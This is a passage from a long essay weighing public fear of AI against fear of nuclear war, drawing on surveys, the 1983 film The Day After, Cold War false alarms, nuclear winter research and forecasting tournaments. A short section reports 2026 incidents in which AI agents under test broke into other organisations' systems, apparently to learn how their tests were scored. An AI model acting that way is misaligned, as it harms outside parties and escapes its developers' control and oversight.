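The headlines made extinction seem more plausible. They mostly had no effect on concern about immediate harms or raised it slightly, whereas displacement would have lowered it. The exception was the May result for impact, a fall of 0.42 points that narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). On its own, that result would have been fair evidence for Horvitz's side.

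The larger June study did not replicate this result. Its effect and P value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small loss of concern is still possible, but one as large as in May is unlikely. In May each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while in June participants rated all of them. Only the May sample included Britons.

In every group of the June study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if taken literally, since extinction would be far worse than misinformation. Perhaps they used the scale loosely or found extinction hard to take seriously. Either way, Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that science-fiction scenarios dominated participants' thinking.

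Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against part of Horvitz's fourth claim. The harm he most wanted people to notice in 2017 was machine-made propaganda, and misinformation was among the immediate harms in the study. But the experiments do not compare AI with nuclear war. A headline about rogue AI can easily remind readers of other problems with AI, and there is less reason to expect it to remind them of missiles. Fear of rogue AI could therefore displace fear of nuclear war even if it does not displace other worries about AI. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants how important other societal issues were, which comes closer to testing this, but the main text of their article gives no result for that question.

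The treatment was also only five headlines, which is very little compared with a year of news. By 2024, many people in the control group must already have read warnings about extinction. The outcomes were answers in the same survey, so the study can't show what people would pay attention to a month later or how a foundation would divide its budget.

No other team seems to have published a replication, but others have responded to the result. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, welcomed the finding and argued that people should generally presume such claims of distraction to be false. It quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, who conceded that he had been wrong about distraction but distinguished individuals' opinions from the behaviour of advocacy coalitions. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism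 in the age of Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction, accepting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes herself was careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Campaigners have meanwhile found that the threat of extinction moves few people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme for mobilising them. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Most of the team work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI governance, so they had no obvious motive to play the danger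 down. If their result stands, existential risk does not hold people's attention especially well, although critics say it takes all the attention.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. According to the hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. The 2008 recession seemed to support this, because concern about climate change fell as people began to worry about their jobs and savings.

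The COVID-19 pandemic was a much stricter test. A frightening new danger reached almost everyone within a few weeks, for reasons unrelated to how people felt about the climate. If people have a finite pool of worry, their worry about climate change should have dropped sharply.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. They found no significant change in three of four measures of how serious respondents thought climate change was. The average for the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Respondents had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. More of them considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future (55%) than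 COVID-19 (33%).

Lorraine Whitmarsh, one of the team, had earlier found signs of displacement after the 2008 recession. She and her colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any stable worry could be called a permanent member afterwards. Their study also had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic. School strikes and the Australian wildfires happened between the two surveys and could have raised concern about climate change while COVID-19 lowered it. However, few respondents had taken part in the protests, and hearing about these events did not correlate with changes in how serious they thought climate change was.

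Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British posts on Twitter. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Other people in Britain still rated climate change about as serious as before.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber, who proposed the theory, is a co-author.

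Regression results in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, show that as daily case numbers rose, people thought slightly less about climate change and terrorism. Worry about terrorism did not change, and worry about climate change rose slightly. Worry about the economy rose several times faster than worry about climate change, which makes sense because the pandemic also threatened the economy. Fears seem to rise together when people see the dangers as connected.

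Other researchers read the pandemic as support for Weber's original idea. Political scientists at Stony Brook University studied Twitter posts about climate change from 2019 to 2021 and found that, as cases and deaths rose, the posts became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. They concluded that the pandemic had redirected public attention, as WSHU reported in *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022). But the most anxious users may have switched to posting about the virus, which would make climate posts calmer even if no one feared climate change less. In Germany, by contrast, *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) found that people who already cared about climate change and the environment cared more intensely for some time.

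War may have a stronger effect. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflict, though it describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed. The size and closeness of the new danger could both matter, since a person under bombardment faces a more pressing danger than someone working from home.

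The pandemic studies suggest, with regard to Horvitz's remark, that a surge of interest in AI could make people think or talk about nuclear war less often without greatly reducing their fear of it. That is close to what the polls show, since people report high levels of nuclear fear whenever pollsters ask about it but rarely bring it up themselves. But AI in 2017 drew much less attention than COVID-19 did in 2020. If a pandemic that closed schools and offices barely reduced concern about climate change, films and newspaper articles about robots are unlikely to have made people forget about nuclear weapons.

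### What The Day After changed

In November 1983, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film that shows ordinary people in the Midwest before and after a nuclear attack. The broadcast gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the effect of a frightening story. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, obtained copies in advance and organised viewing parties. Supporters of the government's deterrence policy feared that the film would overwhelm the public. Both sides expected viewers to absorb the images and act on them.

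Predictions that *The Day After* would change policy views were largely wrong. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They found that it did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new campaign against the weapons. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, even though the film's admirers had hoped it would discredit his arms policies.

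One reason may be that few people were left to persuade. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, notes that in some polls as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze by 1982, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. A film about the effects of nuclear war could not reduce that doubt. Overpeck still concludes that the film drew many Americans into the debate.

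Answers to questions about feelings changed more than answers to questions about policy. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and the same people again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them. They rated their chances of survival lower and had less desire to survive. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

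This combination is hard to interpret. People may intend to join a protest that they doubt will work, or they may say so to an interviewer because it seems the right answer after such a film. In a small study, Steyaert (1985) gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast. He expected the film to weaken viewers' resolve, because it frightened them without offering any way to remove the threat. He found that attitudes shifted only among the students who had not watched it.

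Schofield and Pavelchak likewise found many of their effects across the whole sample, including people who never saw the film. They attribute this to the weeks of publicity around it. If they are right, comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss much of the effect, because the non-viewers had also been thinking about nuclear war. Measuring the effect of AI warnings outside a laboratory is difficult for the same reason, since hardly anyone has avoided them.

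The extra salience probably did not last long. In Gallup's regular surveys, slightly fewer Americans named war or international tension as the country's most important problem in February 1984 than in the month before the broadcast. The studies of the film also cover only nuclear war, so they don't show whether watching it made viewers care less about unemployment or crime, as displacement would require.

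### AI as an arms race

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether describing AI as comparable to nuclear weapons changes which policies people prefer. Researchers have come closer by testing the idea of an AI arms race between the United States and China. The main study is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American attitudes to AI by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

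All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a national security official. The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

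Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's appeal to common humanity contained the same warning of catastrophic war but had no such effect, so the warning alone cannot explain the result. It would be unwise to build a campaign on one clear effect among several comparisons.

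The control group also read that a race was beginning, so GovAI tested the effect of arguments about an arms race, not of describing AI as one. Many respondents did not see the two policies as mutually exclusive. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (correlation −0.05).

Polls suggest that the thought of a rival can instead increase support for AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53% did if another country was developing them. Gallup did not report this as a randomised comparison, so some of the rise may come from the order of the questions. Competition has swayed voters less on regulating AI companies. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026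 that most would choose stricter rules even if that might cede the lead to China.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked about half of its participants to imagine being a US president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. All participants then estimated the chances of various kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The experiment had only 42 participants, all from a LessWrong channel on Telegram, so it is at most weak evidence for the increase its title suggests.

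Horvitz blamed films for the public's fear of AI, and a framing experiment bears directly on this claim. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues varied both the words and the pictures in a nationally representative American survey. People who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made a difference only in combination with the text. This gives little support to the idea that the Terminator's face is enough to turn people against AI, though a still image is much weaker than a two-hour film.

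### Legislatures, newsrooms and funders

Displacement is more plausible among institutions than among individuals. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time for debate, a newspaper's front page has limited space, and a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on two problems. Survey experiments cannot detect displacement among institutions.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the usual argument about institutions into premises, each of which needs its own evidence. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention from present harms. ChatGPT might better explain the hype and investment, because it attracted investment and also made people worry about where the technology was heading. In another version, talk of existential risk gives technology executives a prominent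 role, which they use to argue for self-regulation. The paper accepts that such lobbying could well be a distraction, but questions whether talk of extinction made the executives prominent.

Both sides can cite government action in late 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Days later, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at which three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to harms such as bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable unless those processes fail, in which case it amounts to displacement.

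Fear of losing to China may draw more of legislators' attention than fear of extinction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the language of an arms race to hold back regulation. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not to burden developers with European-style rules. This is good evidence that politicians use the argument, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

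The evidence on newsrooms is more limited. The review of young people's climate anxiety cites findings that attention to media coverage of climate change fell during the pandemic, but a comparable study of nuclear war and AI would have to track both subjects in the same newspapers over many years.

Foundations continued to fund work on AI's present harms after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they evidently still received substantial funding.

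Nuclear work did lose money while AI work gained it, but fear of an AI catastrophe is a poor explanation for the change. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy research, announced that it would leave the field. The same year it gave $1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, a new organisation that studies the harms of existing AI systems, not how to prevent an AI catastrophe. The grant was far smaller than the nuclear programme MacArthur was closing, and the foundation acted after an evaluation had cast doubt on whether that programme could reach its main goal.

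Most of the money for preventing an AI catastrophe has come from newer donors, above all Open Philanthropy, which is funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. These donors were not among the traditional supporters of arms control, so their AI grants took little from existing arms control budgets. Some of them fund both causes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI risk, also runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. If these donors had worried less about AI, they might have given more to nuclear work, or they might never have taken an interest in global catastrophes.

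## What near misses and risk estimates show about the two dangers

The attention or money a danger deserves depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be, which opinion polls don't measure. For nuclear war, much of the evidence about likelihood comes from near misses, events that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Several of the best-known ones happened between 1979 and 1983, while public fear was building. How close any of them came to war is less certain than popular accounts suggest.

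### False warnings in 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed data from satellites and radars used to detect Soviet missiles. It passed the results to three other command posts. When a signal looked odd, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. If they suspected a real threat, they held a second call with more senior people. A third call would have included the president.

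*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counted these calls for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four incidents reached the second level, and no incident had ever reached the third.

Each of the four incidents had a different cause. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo from the same day, notes that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. On 9 November, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live display. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril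 Islands as part of a training exercise. The fourth incident, on 3 June, began with a faulty computer chip.

The November warning showed 1,400 missiles on their way to North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without him on board. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the diplomatic quarrel that followed. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Carter's officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote privately that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

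On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers at every command post had decided that the warning was false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different posts showed different attacks. NORAD had been testing its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip was randomly turning some of the zeros into twos. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

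The most famous story from this period may have been assigned to the wrong false alarm. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning saying that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the warning. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The number fits June better, because the fault that month produced stray twos and could easily have displayed 2,200.

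Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" in June. They argued that the system as a whole had worked, because people had caught the computer's error. That is a fair description of what happened, but the political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that officers might have reacted differently if the fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries. The training launch in March came less than three months before the chip failed, so such a coincidence was plausible.

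### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to check alarms from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and told his superiors that the alarm was false.

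Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a probable cause. The satellite viewed a missile base in Montana across the edge of the Earth, an angle that normally kept sunlight out of its sensors. That night the satellite, the base and the sun were in line. High clouds over Montana could have reflected sunlight straight at the satellite and produced the same bright infrared signal as a missile's exhaust. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits the Soviet response, since the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the following year to watch the same bases from a different angle.

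It is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have fired as soon as its satellites reported an attack, although the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war depends on that assumption. At least three higher levels of command had to assess any alarm, and Soviet planners expected to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory. If commanders at every level had believed the alarm, the likely result was a preliminary order to prepare the forces for retaliation.

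Petrov's decision was still a good one. He had only minutes to think, and he did not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, apparently because commanders believed it was a spy plane, and that mistake had also passed through a chain of command.

### Able Archer

NATO ended its autumn exercises in 1983 with Able Archer, which ran from 7 to 11 November. Headquarters staff rehearsed a response to an imaginary Soviet invasion of Western Europe and practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Many books and documentaries have claimed that the Kremlin mistook the exercise for preparations for a real attack and nearly struck first.

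The best official support for this view is a secret report from February 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advised the White House. After reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the Board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year effort to get it released, and they consider it the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

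According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair, the Board emphasised intelligence that had not been available in 1983 and 1984. Most of it came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had secretly worked for the British and defected in 1985. The Board also pointed to the behaviour of Soviet forces, which flew more than 36 intelligence missions in response to the exercise, many more than in earlier years. They halted all other military flights for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters also carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.

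The *Editorial Note* also reprints a memo by Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe at the time. He learned on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on heightened alert. He later estimated that at least 108 of them could have been armed and ready to leave within half an hour. He advised his commander not to raise the American alert level. A few weeks later he read an intelligence report that another Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". If he had known this in time, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

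Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the Soviet leadership never expected an attack. He traces most of the evidence for the scare to a single source, Gordievsky, whose memories all four main published accounts retell. Gordievsky said the alarm came through Project RYaN, a Soviet-bloc effort to detect preparations for a nuclear strike, but Miles found in Eastern European archives that RYaN was far from operational in 1983.

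The memoirs of Soviet leaders and generals also don't mention Able Archer, although they often mention the Korean airliner as a moment of great danger. In 1981, Yuri Andropov, who led the country during the exercise, told an East German colleague that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. Miles also argues that documents showing that some American officials thought the Soviets were frightened are not evidence that the Soviets were frightened.

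Miles makes a convincing case that the Kremlin was not about to launch a first strike. He is less able to show that the exercise was safe, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and a Soviet commander could have armed his aircraft as a precaution without anyone in Moscow expecting a war. If Perroots had recommended the same precaution, each side would have seen the other preparing. The *Editorial Note* says that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises, but that the reason remains unclear.

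In 1983, the public did not know about Petrov's alarm or the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. Gordievsky's account of that reaction first appeared in print in 1988, and Petrov's story came out after the Cold War. These incidents therefore cannot explain the public's fear at the time, though they may show that it was justified.

### Nuclear winter

Most people in the early 1980s already expected a nuclear war to kill hundreds of millions through blast, fire and radiation. In 1983 scientists warned that burning cities would also send soot high into the atmosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The soot would spread around the world, block sunlight and cool the land, so harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

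In *Nuclear Winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) estimated these effects with models first developed to study volcanic eruptions. In many of their simulations of a large war, temperatures on land fell to between −15°C and −25°C. They described the results as "necessarily imprecise", but the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the team, wrote in a separate article that year that governments had to reduce their arsenals as fast as possible to "a small percentage" of their existing size (Sagan, 1983).

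The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which would keep nearby land warmer. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found milder cooling. They thought a global apocalypse very improbable, but still expected serious damage to farming. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), the original team of Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote that changes to the many quantities in their calculation had largely cancelled out, so the predicted effects had changed little.

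Scientists still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send high into the atmosphere. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion people to starve. But in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated city fires and found that a war between India and Pakistan would send too little soot to high altitudes to cause a nuclear winter. Whether a nuclear war remains a regional disaster or causes a worldwide famine can therefore depend on how much the cities burn and how high the smoke rises.

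The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment requested by the US Congress, found major uncertainties at every stage of the calculation. These uncertainties accumulate from one stage to the next, and are greatest for fires and smoke and for how people would respond to food shortages. The committee did not assess radioactive fallout. At the launch, panel members asked researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and not only the extreme ones, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

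Scientists have neither refuted nor confirmed the 1983 warning of nuclear winter. It matters to whether nuclear war is an existential risk, because famine could reach people far from any target. But the direct effects of such a war were already reason enough to fear it.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The absence of nuclear war proves little about whether people worried too much, as a short calculation shows. It is still the most common argument that they did. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) notes that many people, especially in countries with nuclear weapons, see the decades since 1945 as proof that deterrence works.

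Suppose the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The probability of getting through 80 years without a war is then (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Probability of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 1%, the chance of avoiding one for eight decades would be about 45%, compared with 92% if the yearly chance were 0.1%. The absence of a nuclear war therefore favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to about 67%.

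The absence of nuclear war counts strongly against very high estimates of the risk. If the chance had been 10% a year, only about one world in 4,600 would have avoided war for 80 years. Anyone who thought in 1983 that war was more likely than not within a few years was probably wrong about the odds, not just lucky that war didn't happen.

Neither assumption in the calculation is realistic. The danger was surely greater during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in an ordinary year, so an average over 80 years is a poor guide to the risk in any single year. Events in one year also affect the risk in later ones. After the failures of June 1980, NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings of an attack, which should have made later years a little safer. A long run of luck may have the opposite effect if it persuades governments that their systems cannot fail.

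On these figures, the fear of the 1980s was not clearly a technology panic. If the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1%, the chance within five years was about 5%, so the 63% of Americans who told TIME in 1981 that they saw a real chance of war in that period could have been right. Few people would board an aircraft with a one in twenty chance of crashing, and a nuclear war would have killed far more people than a crash. If the yearly chance was 0.1%, the five-year chance was about one in 200, which is still reasonable to worry about when the harm is so large. To show that the public panicked, a critic would need evidence that the true risk was far smaller than this, and the fact that no war happened is not enough.

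### What survivors can and cannot learn

The calculation may even give too much weight to the years of peace. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years since 1945, so anyone who looks back will find a history without such a war, whether the yearly chance was tiny or large. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this survivorship problem leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

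In its strongest form, the argument removes the 2 to 1 advantage. Anyone alive to ask the question is certain to find an unbroken peace under either figure, so finding it is not evidence for one figure over the other.

This applies only to wars that leave no survivors. If a nuclear war in the 1980s had killed half of humanity, the other half would have known about it. If we assume that any nuclear war would have halved the number of people alive to look back, and weight each possible history by that number, peace favours the lower yearly chance by about 1.6 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. For a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the correction would be very small. The survivorship problem is therefore serious for extinction but much less so for the kind of nuclear war most people feared.

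Some philosophers reject the argument even for extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, hears them all fire, and finds himself alive. The prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas likewise argues that a history of survival is ordinary evidence that the risk was low. A defender of the survivorship problem can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas most people alive today were born after 1983 and would never have existed if the world had ended then. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference matters.

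We can avoid part of the dispute by looking at events that would have left almost everyone alive to record them, such as the use of one nuclear weapon on a battlefield. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, despite Korea, Vietnam and many other conflicts. Survivorship bias has very little effect on that record, which suggests that leaders are more reluctant to use these weapons than many people feared. The record is weaker evidence about accidents, because a false warning of an all-out attack could lead to a large war without anyone first deciding to use a single bomb.

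A similar calculation for AI would be almost worthless. Highly capable models have existed for only a few years, too short a time to provide a comparable record of survival. Developers also keep replacing them with more capable ones, so the assumption of a constant yearly risk does not hold.

### Asking forecasters about both dangers

Horvitz told Junn in 2017 that humanity was much more likely to wipe itself out than to be wiped out by machines. Researchers have no suitable record of past cases to count, so they have asked people to estimate the probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, did this for both dangers in a tournament between June and October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on particular risks and on existential risk generally, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The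 participants gave their estimates, argued in teams and revised them.

The Institute published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table gives median estimates of what would happen by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in each row specialize in that danger.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
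| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |

Superforecasters and experts both thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. For catastrophe, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the more likely cause, while experts thought AI was. The extinction estimates count against Horvitz's claim, since he thought machines were the much less likely cause of extinction. They do not test his claim directly, because his comparison also covered engineered diseases, and the question about extinction caused by AI was not limited to machines acting against everyone's wishes.

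The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts reflect what people thought in 2022. In a later study of nuclear risk alone, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Institute asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these answers come to roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year, and both rates are compatible with eighty years of nuclear peace.

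AI researchers have given higher figures for their own field. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power within the next hundred years. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers. This question was broader than the tournament's because it included loss of power, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The Institute's newest AI survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers when AI will outperform leading professionals, not the risk of extinction.

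We have good reasons not to put much weight on any of these numbers. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would be left to check a forecast that came true. The experts may have chosen their subjects because they were worried about them, which would raise their estimates. Superforecasters do not have this bias, but they have shown their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, and it may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

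They also did badly on the AI questions that researchers have been able to check. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. People who underestimate progress could also underestimate the danger, although the Institute found that participants with better short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others.

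The wording of a question can affect a risk estimate more than anything the respondent knows. In a follow-up survey of the public, the Institute asked some people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for odds, after showing them examples of very rare events for comparison, and the median answer was about 1 in 15 million. Most people have no stable opinion about such small probabilities, and experts may not either.

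The superforecasters and experts in the tournament had months to persuade each other, with money offered for good arguments, but they still disagreed widely at the end. Their estimates have some value because they had to explain their reasons to people who disagreed. The estimates make it hard to argue that AI is obviously the smaller danger, but they don't establish that AI is five times as likely as nuclear weapons to end humanity.

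### Whether "science fiction" still fits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the OpenAI agents seemed mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored.

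When Horvitz spoke to Junn, machines that took harmful action nobody had authorised appeared mostly in films and hypothetical examples. The incidents of 2026 make that part of the worry a practical problem. They can also be explained without malevolence. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how to score well on a test closely resembles Dietterich and Horvitz's speeding self-driving car.

The claim that AI could end humanity goes far beyond these incidents, which killed no one and ended with people back in control. To cause extinction, a system would need far greater abilities and a way to use them against billions of people, and repeated attempts to stop it would have to fail. The break-ins are evidence about one early step, in which a system acts outside its permission and its developers notice late. They don't show how likely the later steps are, just as a faulty chip in 1980 didn't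 show how likely an American president would have been to believe the warning.

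## What the record of earlier technology alarms shows

Some people who dismiss warnings about AI never try to estimate the danger itself. They argue from history instead. People panicked about one new technology after another, the argument goes, and the fears came to nothing, so the fear of AI will probably come to nothing too. Anyone can use this argument without knowing how AI systems work. It rests on four claims:

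1. Most important new technologies have caused public alarm.
2. Most of those alarms were wrong or greatly exaggerated.
3. AI is similar enough to those technologies for their record to be a guide.
4. Nothing we know about AI in particular outweighs that record.

If all four claims are true, fear of AI is probably exaggerated too. The first has plenty of historical support, and most of the dispute is about the other three.

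### Moral panics and technopanics

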